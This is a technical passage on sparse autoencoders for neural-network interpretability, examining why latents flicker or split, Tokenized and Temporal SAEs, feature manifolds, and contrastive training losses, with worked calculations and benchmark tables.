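How much a latent flickers depends on how far its typical contribution is from the threshold. Suppose $r$ is drawn independently at each token from a normal distribution with a fixed mean. In a 100-token region, the latent switches about 50 times on average if the mean is at the threshold, 26 times if it is one standard deviation above, and 4 times if it is two above. The switch counts are the same for means below the threshold, but the latent is then mostly off. At two standard deviations below, it is on at only two or three of the 100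 tokens, so someone looking for a "legal text" latent might well conclude that there is none. The distance between the mean and the threshold can therefore explain both flickering and missing latents.

These calculations assume that the SAE finds the best code at every position, which a trained encoder only approximates. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests the shrinkage part of the prediction by keeping the set of active latents fixed and re-optimizing only their values. The values rose by nearly a quarter on average in an L1 SAE, while the average did not change in a TopK SAE, which confirms that the L1 penalty pulls values down. Because the set of active latents was fixed, the test could not show whether any latents were off where they should have been on.

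Removing the shrinkage does not remove the flicker. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) removes the shrinkage with a gated SAE, which decides which latents are on separately from estimating their values. The version used in the paper is equivalent to an ordinary encoder with a hard threshold for each latent, and a latent's input can still cross its threshold many times within a region.

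### Losing the ranking under TopK

A TopK SAE can flicker even if the feature's contribution is perfectly constant. Whether a latent stays among the $K$ largest values also depends on its competitors. In this made-up example $K = 2$, and the "legal text" latent has the value 1.0 at every token:

| Token | "Legal text" | Other candidates | Kept | "Legal text" is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.0 | 2.0, 0.6 | 2.0, 1.0 | on |
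| plaintiff | 1.0 | 3.0, 1.5 | 3.0, 1.5 | off |
| shall | 1.0 | 1.8, 0.7 | 1.8, 1.0 | on |
| indemnify | 1.0 | 2.5, 1.2 | 2.5, 1.2 | off |

The latent turns off at "plaintiff" and "indemnify", the two most distinctly legal words, because the SAE has more to encode there. Anyone who looked only at where the latent was active might think it responded to function words. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the same effect can occur between consecutive frames of a video.

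BatchTopK avoids this particular problem. Its cutoff is the same at every position, so a feature with a constant value of 1.0 would be on at all four tokens or at none. A feature whose value varies around the cutoff would still flicker.

### The cost of recording a long run

As in the example of the ten languages, counting bits shows how much a position-wise description wastes. Suppose a feature is on at 5% of tokens, in runs that average 100 tokens, and the task is to record where it is on in as few bits as possible. If the code treats every token independently, the cost per token is the entropy

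$$H(0.05) = -0.05\log_2 0.05 - 0.95\log_2 0.95 \approx 0.286 \text{ bits}.$$

A two-state Markov chain also uses the state at the previous token. For runs to average 100 tokens, the feature must turn off with probability 0.01 at each step. For it to be on 5% of the time, it must turn on with probability $0.01 \times 0.05/0.95$, or about 0.00053. The cost per token is then

$$0.05\,H(0.01) + 0.95\,H(0.00053) \approx 0.010 \text{ bits}.$$

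A text of 10,000 tokens would contain about five runs, and recording them would take about 102 bits instead of 2,864, which is about 28 times fewer.

The independent code would also use 0.286 bits per token if the feature were on at 5% of tokens scattered at random. Under independent coding, then, the feature's persistence neither lengthens nor shortens the code, which agrees with the calculation for the L1 penalty.

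The two codes differ most sharply when a feature turns off for one token in the middle of a run. The independent code uses 4.3 bits to record "on" and 0.07 to record "off", so this gap saves more than 4 bits. The Markov code uses 6.6 bits to switch the feature off and 10.9 to switch it back on, while keeping it on throughout takes almost none. When the evidence for the feature at a token is weak, the shortest encoding therefore has a gap under the independent code but not under the Markov code.

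An SAE does not literally minimize bits, but each position where a latent is on adds to the penalty under L1 or uses one of the k slots under TopK. Neither method penalizes a latent for switching on or off between positions, so training does not discourage flicker.

### Common tokens and Tokenized SAEs

The other explanation, which Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) argue for in *Tokenized SAEs*, is that short token sequences dominate the training data and push the dictionary toward local features. In a large collection of web pages, they found many sequences that were more than a million times as common as an arbitrary one. They estimated that 35% to 45% of the latents in a public SAE for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs.

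They also compared the activation at the end of a text with the activations that the network computes for single tokens without context. In every model and layer they tested, the closest match was the text's own last token or a near-identical one more than 20% of the time. One of the models, Gemma 2B, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the last token clearly has a strong effect on the activation.

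The similarity measurement suggests a reason why region-wide features go missing. If the last token determines much of the activation, region-wide features have to share what is left, and their contributions may lie near the threshold or low in the TopK ranking. The frequency of short sequences is not a sufficient explanation by itself. If 5% of the training tokens are in French, a "French" latent has as many tokens to learn from as a latent for a word that makes up 5% of the text, though they come from fewer separate passages.

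Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is a lookup table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The decoder adds the current token's vector to its output:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(\text{token}).$$

The table covers what the token contributes on its own, so the latents don't need to encode it. On GPT-2 small, these Tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active latents. In preliminary tests on Pythia 1.4B, replacing the activation with a Tokenized SAE's reconstruction raised the network's prediction loss by 4.5% at layer 12 and 12.1% at layer 20, compared with 7.6% and 15.5% for ordinary SAEs.

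Part of this gain could come from having more vectors, since the table for GPT-2 has about 50,000 and the SAEs had only 12,288 latents. A reader raised this objection to the earlier post that introduced the method, also called *Tokenized SAEs*. The developers replied that a tokenized SAE with 6,144 latents reconstructed better than an ordinary one with 49,152, even though the two have roughly the same number of vectors when the table is counted. This comparison favors the table but isn't conclusive, because the ordinary SAE was still improving slightly faster when training stopped.

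The table changed which latents the SAE learned, but there is little sign that it helped the SAE learn region-wide features. In a blind scoring of only 20 latents, average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale for TopK SAEs. But when Dooms and Wilhelm listed the first 25 latents of a tokenized TopK SAE, only one represented an overall theme, movie storylines. Most of the others that they could interpret responded to parts of words or short sequences. The SAE seems to have used most of the capacity that the table freed for somewhat longer local patterns.

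A later count found single-token latents to be much rarer. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for latents whose strongest activations fall mostly on one complete word. In the same family of SAEs for GPT-2 small, they found 364 such latents among 294,912 across all layers, and 91% of the 364 were in the first layer. Looser cutoffs that also admitted word fragments raised the count to 7,171, or 2.4% of all latents.

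Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Dooms and Wilhelm count a latent that responds to "weeks", "months" and "years" as token reconstruction, but the same latent fails the single-word test of Cho and colleagues. Neither count shows whether common tokens crowd out region-wide features. One could test this by training two SAEs on the same texts, with the most common tokens thinned out for one of them, and comparing how much of each labeled region their latents cover.

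## Whether correlation inflates the number of features

A feature that stays active across many tokens can make an SAE's description of a text longer without making its dictionary larger. A "French" latent that stays on for 100 tokens accounts for 100 activations, but it is still one latent. With $K = 50$ active latents per token, the description of a 1,000-token text contains 50,000 activations, and doubling the length of the text doubles that number. The dictionary doesn't grow, because the researcher chose its size before training.

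Correlation between positions clearly inflates the number of activations, but its effect on the number of latents is less obvious. The L1 and TopK losses don't depend on the order of the activations, so order alone cannot increase the number of latents needed.

The arguments for inflation depend on which activations occur, not on their order. When a property changes gradually from one position to the next, like the direction of an edge along a curved outline, the activations lie on a curve or surface instead of at a few isolated points. An SAE may divide this curve or surface among many latents. It would do the same if the positions were shuffled, but correlation and this kind of geometry tend to occur together because gradual change produces both.

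### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several latents divide one feature among them. Each is active at only some of the positions where the feature is present, but together they cover all or most of those positions. Researchers usually notice splitting when they train a larger dictionary and find several latents where the smaller dictionary had one.

Absorption involves a general feature and a specific one that never occurs without it, such as punctuation and commas. The latent for the general feature stops firing where the specific feature is present. This need not increase the number of latents, since there can be two latents for the two features both before and after absorption.

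*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty in a family of SAEs that all reconstruct the two features perfectly. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 measures how much absorption each SAE has, and the penalty falls as $\delta$ rises, provided the specific feature ever occurs.

A small version shows how this works. Let $g$ and $s$ be perpendicular directions of length one for the general and the specific feature. The general latent has direction $g$ and value $(g - \delta s)\cdot x$. The specific latent has direction $s + \delta g$ and value $s \cdot x$. Where only the general feature is present, $x = g$ and the code is $(1, 0)$. Where both are present, $x = g + s$, the code is $(1-\delta,\, 1)$, and the decoder returns

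$$(1-\delta)\,g + (s + \delta g) = g + s.$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. If the penalty is the total length of the two contributions, then where both features are present it equals $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to about 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. The calculation does not depend on the order of the positions, so absorption does not require correlated data either.

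### When similar activations must use different latents

Lubana and colleagues argue that a small sparsity budget $K$ forces an SAE to switch latents between similar activations. They suppose that the activations lie on a smooth surface with local dimension $m$, the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point and stay on the surface. A curve has $m = 1$ and a sphere has $m = 2$. They conclude that if $K \le m$ and the reconstruction error is low, some neighborhood of the point contains two activations with different sets of active latents.

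The proof is by contradiction. If every activation near the point had the same support, the decoder would combine the same $K$ directions throughout, and the reconstructions would lie in a flat $K$-dimensional region. A patch with more than $K$ dimensions does not fit in such a region, so the error could not be low.

This argument covers $K < m$ but not $K = m$, where the proposition can fail. For example, two latents can reconstruct every point of a suitably placed flat two-dimensional patch without switching.

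The size of the error also matters, because an SAE that is allowed an error of $\varepsilon$ can give the same code to all activations within $\varepsilon$ of some point. The BatchTopK SAE that explained 79% of the variance on web text had a typical error of about $\sqrt{0.21} \approx 0.46$ times the typical distance of an activation from the mean. The proposition does not imply a switch between activations much closer together than that.

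Nor does frequent switching require a large dictionary. With 30 latents and $K = 3$, there are 4,060 possible supports.

Whether real activations meet the condition $K < m$ is an open question. Lubana and colleagues measured a rising dimension, but this doesn't settle the question because their measurement reflects variety among texts, not local dimension. They first tried more standard estimators, but found that these either needed too much computation or tended to saturate.

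Single features appear to have far fewer dimensions than the usual budgets allow. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries whose units are blocks of directions instead of single directions. On the vision model DINOv3, they allowed up to 16 directions per block, but the average block effectively used about three. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied features of Llama-3.1-8B that form simple shapes, including a circle for the days of the week and a helix for years. Their SAEs had budgets of 64, 128 and 256, so none of these shapes could use up the budget by itself.

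But an activation is a sum of many features, and their dimensions add up. If 20 three-dimensional features vary independently around some activation, the local dimension is 60, just under a budget of 64. With 30 such features it is 90, which exceeds the budget, so the SAE must switch. Neither study counted the continuous features present at one position, which would be necessary to tell which case applies.

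If the local dimension stays below the budget, the proposition does not predict switching, so any splitting must have another cause. A large budget can itself cause splitting. Bhalla and colleagues made artificial activations by adding points from 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and budgets from 3 to 25. They measured how well a small fixed group of latents reconstructed each shape, and this score peaked at a budget of about four. At lower budgets, unrelated shapes shared latents, and at higher budgets, many redundant latents were active at every point.

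The SAEs trained on Llama looked like the high-budget case. Their reconstruction of each shape kept improving as latents were added, even after the latents far outnumbered the dimensions the shape occupies. So raising $K$ can remove the need to switch without making the code compact.

### A circle of activations

A circle is the simplest surface on which splitting pays off. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius one, and the SAE has $n$ latents whose directions are also evenly spaced. If only one latent may be active, the best choice is the nearest direction, and the average squared error is

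$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{4\pi/n}.$$

More latents always lower this error. If two may be active, four latents pointing right, up, left and down already reconstruct every point exactly, so extra latents cannot improve the reconstruction. But they can still lower an L1 penalty. The average sum of the code for an exact reconstruction is $\tan(\pi/n)/(\pi/n)$, which approaches one as the directions fill the circle:

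| Latents | Error with one active | Average L1 sum, exact reconstruction | Cosine between neighboring directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 1.27 | 0 |
| 8 | 5% | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 0.6% | 1.01 | 0.97 |

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found this pattern when they trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents and leveled off only after dozens. In the SAE with 24 latents, each latent was active on a short arc.

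On correlated data, this division turns one lasting feature into a series of brief ones. Suppose an object in a video rotates once in 240 frames, and its activation moves once around the circle. If the dictionary represents the object's orientation with 24 latents, one active at a time, each latent is on for ten of the 240 frames.

### A phrase with a different activation at each token

Splitting can also happen without a smooth surface. Suppose the network represents a fixed phrase of $L$ tokens, such as "beyond a reasonable doubt", with a different unit vector at each token. If these vectors are perpendicular to each other and the SAE can use only one active latent for the phrase at each token, it needs $L$ latents to reconstruct them exactly. A single latent could explain at most $1/L$ of their total squared length, or a quarter for a four-token phrase.

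The number of activations is $L$ whether one latent stays active throughout or $L$ latents each activate once in turn. In this case, splitting enlarges the dictionary without making the code denser, so measuring $L_0$ would not reveal the splitting.

Fewer latents are needed if the activations in a phrase share a component. Let the activation at token $i$ be $a\,c + b\,e_i$, where $c$ is a direction for the phrase, $e_i$ is a direction for the word, and all the directions are perpendicular, with $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. A latent for $c$ can stay active through the whole phrase and explain a fraction $a^2$ of the squared length. The word directions need latents too, but other phrases can reuse them. For 1,000 five-token phrases built from 500 words, this scheme takes 1,500 latents, while a separate latent for each token of each phrase takes 5,000. However, the shared scheme needs two active latents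 per token instead of one, so a tight limit on active latents favors the larger dictionary.

A position-wise SAE applies the same encoder and decoder at every position, so a phrase that produces the same activations elsewhere in the text also produces the same latents and doesn't need new ones. Without this weight sharing, an autoencoder that read a 100-token text as one long vector might need a separate copy of a four-token pattern for each of its 97 possible starting points.

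Weight sharing doesn't join the $L$ latents within the phrase, a problem that convolutional filters spanning several positions address. It is also less effective when a pattern's activations change as the pattern moves. In an image, a shape that moves by one whole patch may produce the same activation at the next position, but if it moves by half a patch, the patch boundaries cut it differently and it may activate other latents.

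### Dividing a common surface or finding rarer features

A larger dictionary could use its extra latents to represent rarer features or to divide common surfaces more finely. Michaud and colleagues model this choice by adapting a theory of how neural networks improve with size. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The expected loss then separates into one term per feature,

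$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ is present, $n_i$ is the number of latents assigned to it, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature. The best SAE assigns each new latent wherever it lowers the total most.

If every feature is either present or absent, one latent per feature is enough, and a dictionary of $N$ latents finds the $N$ most common features. With a surface, each additional latent can keep lowering the loss. Suppose a surface appears at 10% of positions and its loss with $n$ latents is $n^{-0.05}$. Adding a latent to the 1,000 that already cover it lowers the total loss by about $0.1 \times 0.05 \times 1000^{-1.05}$, or 3.5 millionths. A latent for a new present-or-absent feature that occurs once in a million positions lowers it by less than one millionth. The SAE therefore does better to add another latent to the common surface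 than to represent the rare feature.

For the general case, Michaud and colleagues assume that feature frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on every feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta > \alpha$, dividing a surface soon stops paying, and the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

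With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only about five times as many features. In a simulation where only one feature, the most common, was a surface with $\beta$ far below $\alpha$, and all the others were either present or absent, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open which case describes real SAEs, because neither exponent is known. To estimate $\alpha$, they ranked the latents of two *Gemma Scope* SAEs by how often they activate. Frequency fell roughly as rank to the power $-0.74$ in one and $-0.57$ in the other, from which they infer an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula has $1 + \alpha$ in the exponent, so these slopes would give an $\alpha$ of about $-0.3$ to $-0.4$. Under the formula, the number of features would then grow as fast as the dictionary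 for any positive $\beta$.

This corrected reading is also weak evidence, because it treats each latent as one feature. When a common feature is split among many latents, each one fires less often and the curve flattens, so the true $\alpha$ could be higher. Still, between the hundredth and the ten-thousandth latent, frequency fell by a factor of 14 in one SAE and 30 in the other. If most of those latents had divided one surface evenly, their frequencies would have been nearly equal.

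The estimates of $\beta$ depend heavily on the shape. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and the loss on the higher-dimensional spheres was still falling at 10,000 latents. When they let the distance from the center vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a feature varied in strength, the loss leveled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider this setting more realistic, and the result is their best argument that surfaces do not cause runaway splitting.

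The encoder is probably the reason, so the result may not carry over to TopK. On a circle with a threshold of 0.9, a latent turns on within 26 degrees of its direction when the feature has strength 1, within 63 degrees at strength 2, and never at strength 0.5. A single threshold therefore cannot give each latent the same arc at every strength. A TopK encoder can, because multiplying the activation by a positive number doesn't change which values are largest (ignoring biases). Michaud and colleagues ran this test only on ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues saw TopK SAEs divide the space around the days of the week by angle, as expected from this argument.

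### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The best-studied case of one family spread over many latents comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Earlier researchers had found neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations, but had found none for some orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained SAEs on activations from the network's early layers, sampled at ten positions per image and shuffled. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curves at several of the missing orientations.

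The extra latents are better than the neurons for finding out what the network can detect. But counting features requires deciding whether curves at 30 and 45 degrees are two features or two values of one feature. Fel and colleagues trained a dictionary of blocks on the same network and found one block that was active at every orientation. The activation's position within the block encoded the orientation. They conclude that the large number of curve latents comes from the SAE, not the network.

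That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. The network's own neurons also divide curves by orientation, so the SAE did not introduce the division. A block also uses more directions than a single latent, and Fel and colleagues gave each block 16. As a curve turned through a full circle, 59% of the variance in the block's output came from a component that completed one cycle, 18% from one that completed two, and 12% from one that completed three. Each component needs two dimensions, so accounting for this 89% of the variance takes six. The block shows that the curve latents belong together, but it does not reduce them to a single direction.

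Blocks make codes shorter. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 three-direction blocks are active takes about 78 bits, while specifying which 30 of 3,000 individual latents are active takes about 239. Fel and colleagues also counted the bits needed for the values, the remaining error and the dictionary, and found that DINOv3 activations took the fewest bits with blocks of two to four directions. This favors treating related directions as a unit, at least in DINOv3.

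The outline of a coin in a photograph passes through every orientation, so a position-wise SAE would describe neighboring stretches of it with different latents. The neighboring activations are related, but a reader can see this in the code only if they already know that the latents form a family.

### Finer latents as real distinctions

Splitting can be useful. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to boundaries between regions, especially those with fur on one side. Gorton found that the SAE appeared to separate it into one latent for boundaries in general and another for fur boundaries at the same orientation. Fur helps distinguish animals from other objects, so merging the two latents would lose useful information.

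Years in Llama are a similar case. Bhalla and colleagues found that most of their SAEs split years into latents for the final digit, which activated once every ten years, and latents that carried information about the decade. This split matches how people write dates, and both kinds of information are useful to a network that has to predict digits.

Other divisions depend on how the researcher trained the SAE. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to two very different curve orientations, and Gorton's SAE represented it mainly with three latents, one for each orientation and one for both. When Gorton trained new SAEs with a higher L1 penalty, the double-curve latent weakened and the two single-curve latents grew stronger. The network was the same each time, so at least some of the division came from the SAE's training setup.

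If the divisions between latents were real, different SAEs should tend to find the same divisions. Bhalla and colleagues found only weak agreement between the dictionary directions of different SAEs, but strong agreement between their codes for activations from a single shape, such as the days of the week. The shape therefore seems more stable across SAEs than the particular latents that divide it.

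### Tests for duplicate latents

The easiest test is to compare the latents' directions. Two latents with a cosine similarity near one are probably duplicates or close neighbors on a finely divided surface. Michaud and colleagues compared each latent with its nearest neighbor in *Gemma Scope* SAEs for the middle of Gemma 2 2B and found few near-identical pairs. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbor was above 0.97. In the one SAE they examined more closely, the nearest neighbor of each such latent never activated in over 250 million tokens, so these pairs were not dividing a surface between them. An SAE for InceptionV1 had many more close pairs, but these could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage.

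The scarcity of close pairs in Gemma is evidence against very fine division, but not against moderate splitting. With eight latents spaced evenly around a circle, neighbors have a similarity of only 0.71, and the four-token phrase above can have four latents with a similarity of zero. Latents for different features can also be similar. After full absorption, a "comma" latent has the direction $s + g$, whose similarity to the "punctuation" direction $g$ is also 0.71.

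Bhalla and colleagues tested five measures for sorting nine latents into groups, using the three most relevant latents for each of three shapes (colors, days and temperature). Cosine similarity and the correlation between activation strengths both failed. The clearest groups came from two measures of activation patterns. The first was how often one latent is active given that another is. The second was an Ising model, a model from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of latents is linked after accounting for all the others. A negative link, where one latent tends to be off when the other is on, also counts as evidence of a group, because latents that cover different parts of the same surface tend not to be active together.

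Two latents that rarely activate together are not necessarily parts of one divided feature. A latent for Korean script and one for Arabic script, for example, are rarely active at the same token but represent different features. For correlated data, it should help to measure how often one latent is active at the token right after another. Latents that divide a phrase would activate in a fixed order, and latents that divide a slowly changing orientation would be followed by latents for neighboring orientations. The two script latents would show neither pattern. However, even a reliable sequence does not prove that two latents belong to one feature, because separate features can also occur in sequence, as "New" and "York" often do.

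Interventions test whether a difference between latents affects the network's output. Bhalla and colleagues took activations in Llama representing particular values, such as temperatures or days, and moved them gradually along the corresponding shape. The probabilities of words like "cold", "warm" and "hot", or of the names of the days, changed smoothly. The network's output therefore depends on position along the shape, which supports the view that finer latents can carry real information. But the smooth change gives no reason to place a boundary at any particular point, and the experiment followed averages of the activations rather than the directions of individual latents.

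A more direct test would replace one latent's contribution with another's at the same strength and see whether the network's output changes. No change would suggest that the latents are duplicates. If the output changes, the interpretation depends on which output the researcher measures. Swapping the latents for the second and third tokens of "beyond a reasonable doubt" would probably change the prediction for the next word, because that prediction depends on the position in the phrase. If predictions a few sentences later stayed the same, the two latents would carry different information about the next word but the same information about the phrase.

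## Training neighboring positions to share features

A position-wise loss does not discourage a latent from turning off in the middle of a region where its feature is present. One direct fix is to add a loss term that compares the codes of neighboring positions, as Temporal SAEs do for text. The underlying idea, that slowly changing quantities are worth extracting, is much older than SAEs.

### Slow feature analysis

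A small eye movement can abruptly change the light on one receptor in the retina, while the objects in view usually change over seconds. *Slow Feature Analysis* (Wiskott, 2003) starts from this difference. The senses provide only the fast signal, so a system that extracts a slowly changing feature from it has probably learned something about the objects.

Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It looks for a function of the input whose output $y_t$ changes as little as possible from one step to the next:

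$$\text{minimize } \langle (y_{t+1}-y_t)^2\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle y\rangle = 0,\;\; \langle y^2\rangle = 1,$$

where the angle brackets stand for averages over time. Without the constraints, the best output would be a constant, which never changes and carries no information about the input. Requiring a variance of one rules this out. If there are several outputs, each must also be uncorrelated with the slower ones, because otherwise they could all copy the slowest.

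Under these constraints, the average squared change is $2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the lag-1 autocorrelation. It is 2 for a feature whose values at successive tokens are independent, and 0.04 for the feature in the earlier example, which occurs in 50-token runs and has $\rho = 0.98$.

However, a slow output need not reflect a cause. Wiskott also derived the slowest possible outputs that don't depend on the input. Over a fixed interval, the slowest is half a cosine wave, the next is a full wave, and so on. In a text, half a wave from the first token to the last would track position. *How slow is slow?* (2009) found that the method can detect signals slower than the force driving the system. *Unsupervised Learning of Spatiotemporally Coherent Metrics* (2014) points out that every method of this kind has to trade slowness against informativeness.

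An SAE's reconstruction term already encourages its features to keep information about the input. Schüler and Wiskott (2025), in *Slow Feature Analysis as Variational Inference Objective*, show that slowness can regularize a reconstruction loss. Temporal SAEs combine slowness and reconstruction in a similar way.

### High-level and low-level latents

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* begins with a model of how people produce text. Each token depends on high-level variables $h_t$, such as the subject and the speaker's intent, and on low-level variables $l_t$, such as a word's grammatical gender. The language model's activation is an invertible function of both, $x_t = g(h_t, l_t)$. The method rests on two assumptions:

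- The high-level variables stay nearly the same throughout a text, so $h_t \approx h_{t'}$ for any two of its tokens.
- The high-level variables nearly determine the activation, so $g(h_t, 0)$ lies within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $x_t$. The low-level variables account for the rest.

The encoder and decoder are those of an ordinary SAE. The first 20% of the latents, about 3,300 out of 16,000, form the high-level part, and the reconstruction loss is that of a Matryoshka SAE with two sizes:

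$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{matr}} = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t^{\text{high}} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $\hat{x}_t^{\text{high}}$ is the reconstruction from the high-level latents alone. The low-level latents learn whatever this reconstruction leaves out. A contrastive loss encourages adjacent tokens to have similar high-level codes but does not constrain their low-level codes.

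The second assumption is more doubtful because the current token strongly affects the activation, as Dooms and Wilhelm found. High-level latents that have to reconstruct the activation by themselves must therefore encode much about that token, while the contrastive loss pushes them to stay the same at the next one. In the trained SAEs, part-of-speech information was split about equally between the two groups of latents, which the researchers attribute to the nested loss.

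A Temporal SAE uses neighboring tokens only during training. Afterward it encodes each activation separately, so it cannot use the previous token to decide whether a feature is present when the current activation is ambiguous. It can only learn directions and thresholds that tend to give consistent feature values at adjacent tokens.

### The contrastive loss on a small batch

Let a batch contain $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens, typically from different texts. Write $s$ for the cosine similarity of two codes, $z_i$ for the high-level code at the current token of pair $i$, and $z'_i$ for the one at the previous token. Training then adds this term to the reconstruction loss:

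$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\frac{e^{s(z_i,z'_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(z_i,z'_j)}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \log\frac{e^{s(z_j,z'_j)}}{\sum_i e^{s(z_i,z'_j)}} .$$

The left-hand term measures how well each current code matches its own predecessor compared with all the other previous codes in the batch. The right-hand term compares each previous code with the current codes in the same way. Mismatched codes, such as $z_1$ and $z'_2$, form the negative pairs.

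Suppose a batch has one pair from a contract and one from a recipe, and the high-level part has three latents. If each text keeps its own latent, each code has similarity 1 with its partner and 0 with the other text. Each logarithm then contributes $-\log\frac{e}{e+1} \approx 0.31$, and the two averages add up to 0.63. The table compares this with two other outcomes, and with a simpler loss that only penalizes the squared change within each pair:

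| | Contract, previous → current | Recipe, previous → current | Contrastive loss | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each text keeps its latent | (2,0,0) → (3,0,0) | (0,1,0) → (0,2,0) | 0.63 | 1 |
| Contract switches latents | (0,0,2) → (3,0,0) | (0,1,0) → (0,2,0) | 1.01 | 7 |
| Same code everywhere | (1,1,1) → (1,1,1) | (1,1,1) → (1,1,1) | 1.39 | 0 |

The simpler loss is lowest when the code is constant. Slow feature analysis excludes this trivial solution by fixing the variance. The contrastive loss excludes it through the negative pairs, because a constant code is the same for the contract and the recipe. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on the code's overall strength, so a rise in strength from 2 to 3 doesn't increase the loss.

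The reconstruction loss prevents a complete collapse, since constant codes reconstruct activations badly. When the researchers trained Pythia-160M SAEs with the simpler loss, the share of latents that ever activated rose by 0.06. The high-level latents did become less informative about the text, so negative pairs seem to help, but these results do not show that they prevent a collapse.

The negative pairs also affect which persistent features the loss favors. In a large batch, the loss rewards similarity within pairs and penalizes the average similarity between texts by about the same amount. (The paper derives a linear version of the loss with this form as a possible replacement.) If a code consists of one latent that stays on throughout a fraction $q$ of texts, the net reward is roughly $1-q$, which is 0.99 for a "contract" latent present in 1% of texts and 0.2 for an "English" latent present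 in 80%. The loss therefore favors features that last and distinguish one passage from others. These include subject matter, unusual layout and an author's style. They also include position in the text, because training mixes pairs from different places in their texts.

### Reconstruction and smoothness

The researchers trained Temporal SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using text from the Pile. They used a budget of $K = 20$ and gave the contrastive loss a weight of 1. The baselines were BatchTopK SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs with the same 20:80 split. In the table, a lower smoothness score means smoother latents. The description score measures how well a language model can use a written description of a latent to predict where it activates.

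| Model and SAE | Variance explained | Smoothness, all latents | High-level part | Low-level part | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Temporal | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Pythia, Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Pythia, BatchTopK | 0.95 | 0.13 | – | – | 0.85 |
| Gemma, Temporal | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
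| Gemma, BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.13 | – | – | 0.83 |

The contrastive loss lowered explained variance by at most 0.01. It hardly changed the smoothness of the dictionary as a whole, because the high-level latents became smoother and the low-level latents became rougher. The pattern was the same on a second measure, based on wavelets, where lower scores mean smoother latents. Compared with the Matryoshka SAE, the high-level score was lower (3.85 against 7.94), the low-level score was higher (13.96 against 9.17), and the overall score was nearly equal (8.33 against 8.09). The loss seems to have separated fast-changing and slow-changing information into different latents more than it made the code smoother overall.

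The improvement in the high-level part confirms that training worked, but it is weak evidence that the method finds better features, because the training loss rewards similar codes at adjacent tokens and the score measures nearly the same property. Luo and colleagues also use the score, for latents that average their past values over learned timescales, which makes them smooth by construction too.

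Smoothness is also easy to produce without learning anything, for example by replacing each latent's value in any SAE with its average over the last 50 tokens. A latent that fires once at strength 10 then has the value 0.2 for 50 tokens, so its largest jump is 50 times smaller, although the code contains no new information. Splitting a feature equally among four identical latents can also lower the score, because each latent's jumps are a quarter as large.

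The contrastive loss did not reduce splitting or absorption on a standard benchmark. The Temporal SAE averaged 2.19 split latents and 0.24 absorption, compared with 1.96 and 0.22 for the Matryoshka SAE. The accompanying text describes the Temporal SAE as having fewer split latents, which contradicts these averages. Both differences are small compared with the variation between the benchmark's tasks, so these results provide no evidence that sharing features between neighbors shrinks a dictionary.

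### Probing for subject, question and part of speech

Labels not used in training provide better evidence. The probing tests described earlier used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Temporal SAEs beat both baselines at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, without losing much on part of speech. The pattern also held on Wikipedia and on a collection of web pages sorted by topic.

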